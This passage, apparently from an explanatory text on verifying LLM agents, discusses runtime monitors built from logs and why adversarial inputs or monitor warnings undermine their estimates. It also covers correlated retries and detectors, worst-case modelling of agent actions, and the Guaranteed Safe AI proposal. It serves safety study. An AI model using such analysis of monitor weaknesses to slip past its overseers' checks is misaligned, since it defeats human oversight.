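Behaviour can also change after the log ends. Wang and Wei collect all their runs in advance and do not update the chain during operation. A new version of the language model, different instructions or different users could change the transition probabilities. Someone who wants the agent to fail will choose inputs that cause failure, so ordinary logs do not show how often those inputs will occur. The monitor's warnings also change the agent's behaviour. The chain describes an agent that has never received a warning,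 so the computed probability no longer applies after the first one.

*Beyond Component Testing* (2026) discusses such monitors, including AgentGuard, and concludes that they are a necessary part of validation but cannot replace other evidence that a system is safe.

### Retries and safeguards that fail together

Developers often let an agent try a task several times. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* describes a refund agent that succeeds in 72 percent of attempts. If five attempts are independent, they all fail with probability 0.28⁵, or about 0.0017, which makes failure look rare. But if the agent always succeeds on 72 percent of tasks and never on the rest, the probability that all five fail is still 0.28. Repeated attempts on the same tasks can distinguish these cases, but the average success rate cannot because it is the same in both.

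The same problem affects safeguards. When two detectors search messages for private data, the second helps little if it makes the same errors as the first, as with the robot that took two camera readings before crossing a corridor. In *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents*, Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues (2026) compute upper limits that hold however these errors depend on each other. They report a better balance between security and usefulness than earlier methods on benchmarks for agents that use terminals and other tools. These limits still require correct error rates for each detector.

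A model can also leave the probabilities of the agent's own actions unspecified. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, reports that some verification systems represent the language model as a source of arbitrary choices, like the actions of an MDP. The result then covers anything the agent might do within the formal model, including actions it has never taken. However, the worst case is often certain failure. For example, a robot that is always allowed to leave the kitchen can leave the stove on.

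A separate safeguard can make the worst case acceptable. Suppose a timer cuts the power to an unattended stove and fails once in 10,000 uses. Whatever the language model does, the probability of an accident that the timer can prevent is then at most 0.0001 each time the robot leaves, and at most 0.01 over 100 departures. As with the airbag, these bounds come from the failure rate of a physical part that someone can test.

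### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) proposes making this kind of argument for AI systems in general. The argument requires a world model that describes how the system affects its surroundings, a specification of what counts as safe, and a verifier that produces a quantitative guarantee. The guarantee can be a sound upper bound on the probability that the system violates the specification, calculated with respect to the world model.

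The proposal calls for a model that covers all future effects that matter for the specification, not a complete model of the world. Where feasible, the model should also allow for more than will actually happen. The relevant effects may fit into a few states for the stove, but they are much harder to identify for an agent that can write software, send messages and spend money.

The definition also allows a set of world models or a probability distribution over them, so the guarantee can account for uncertainty about which model is right. This uncertainty can easily determine most of the result. Suppose the probability of a disaster is 10⁻⁹ under the preferred model and ½ under a second model, which has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being correct. The overall probability is then about 0.0005, or 500,000 times the preferred model's figure. To keep the second model's contribution below 10⁻⁹,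 its chance of being correct would have to be less than two in a billion.
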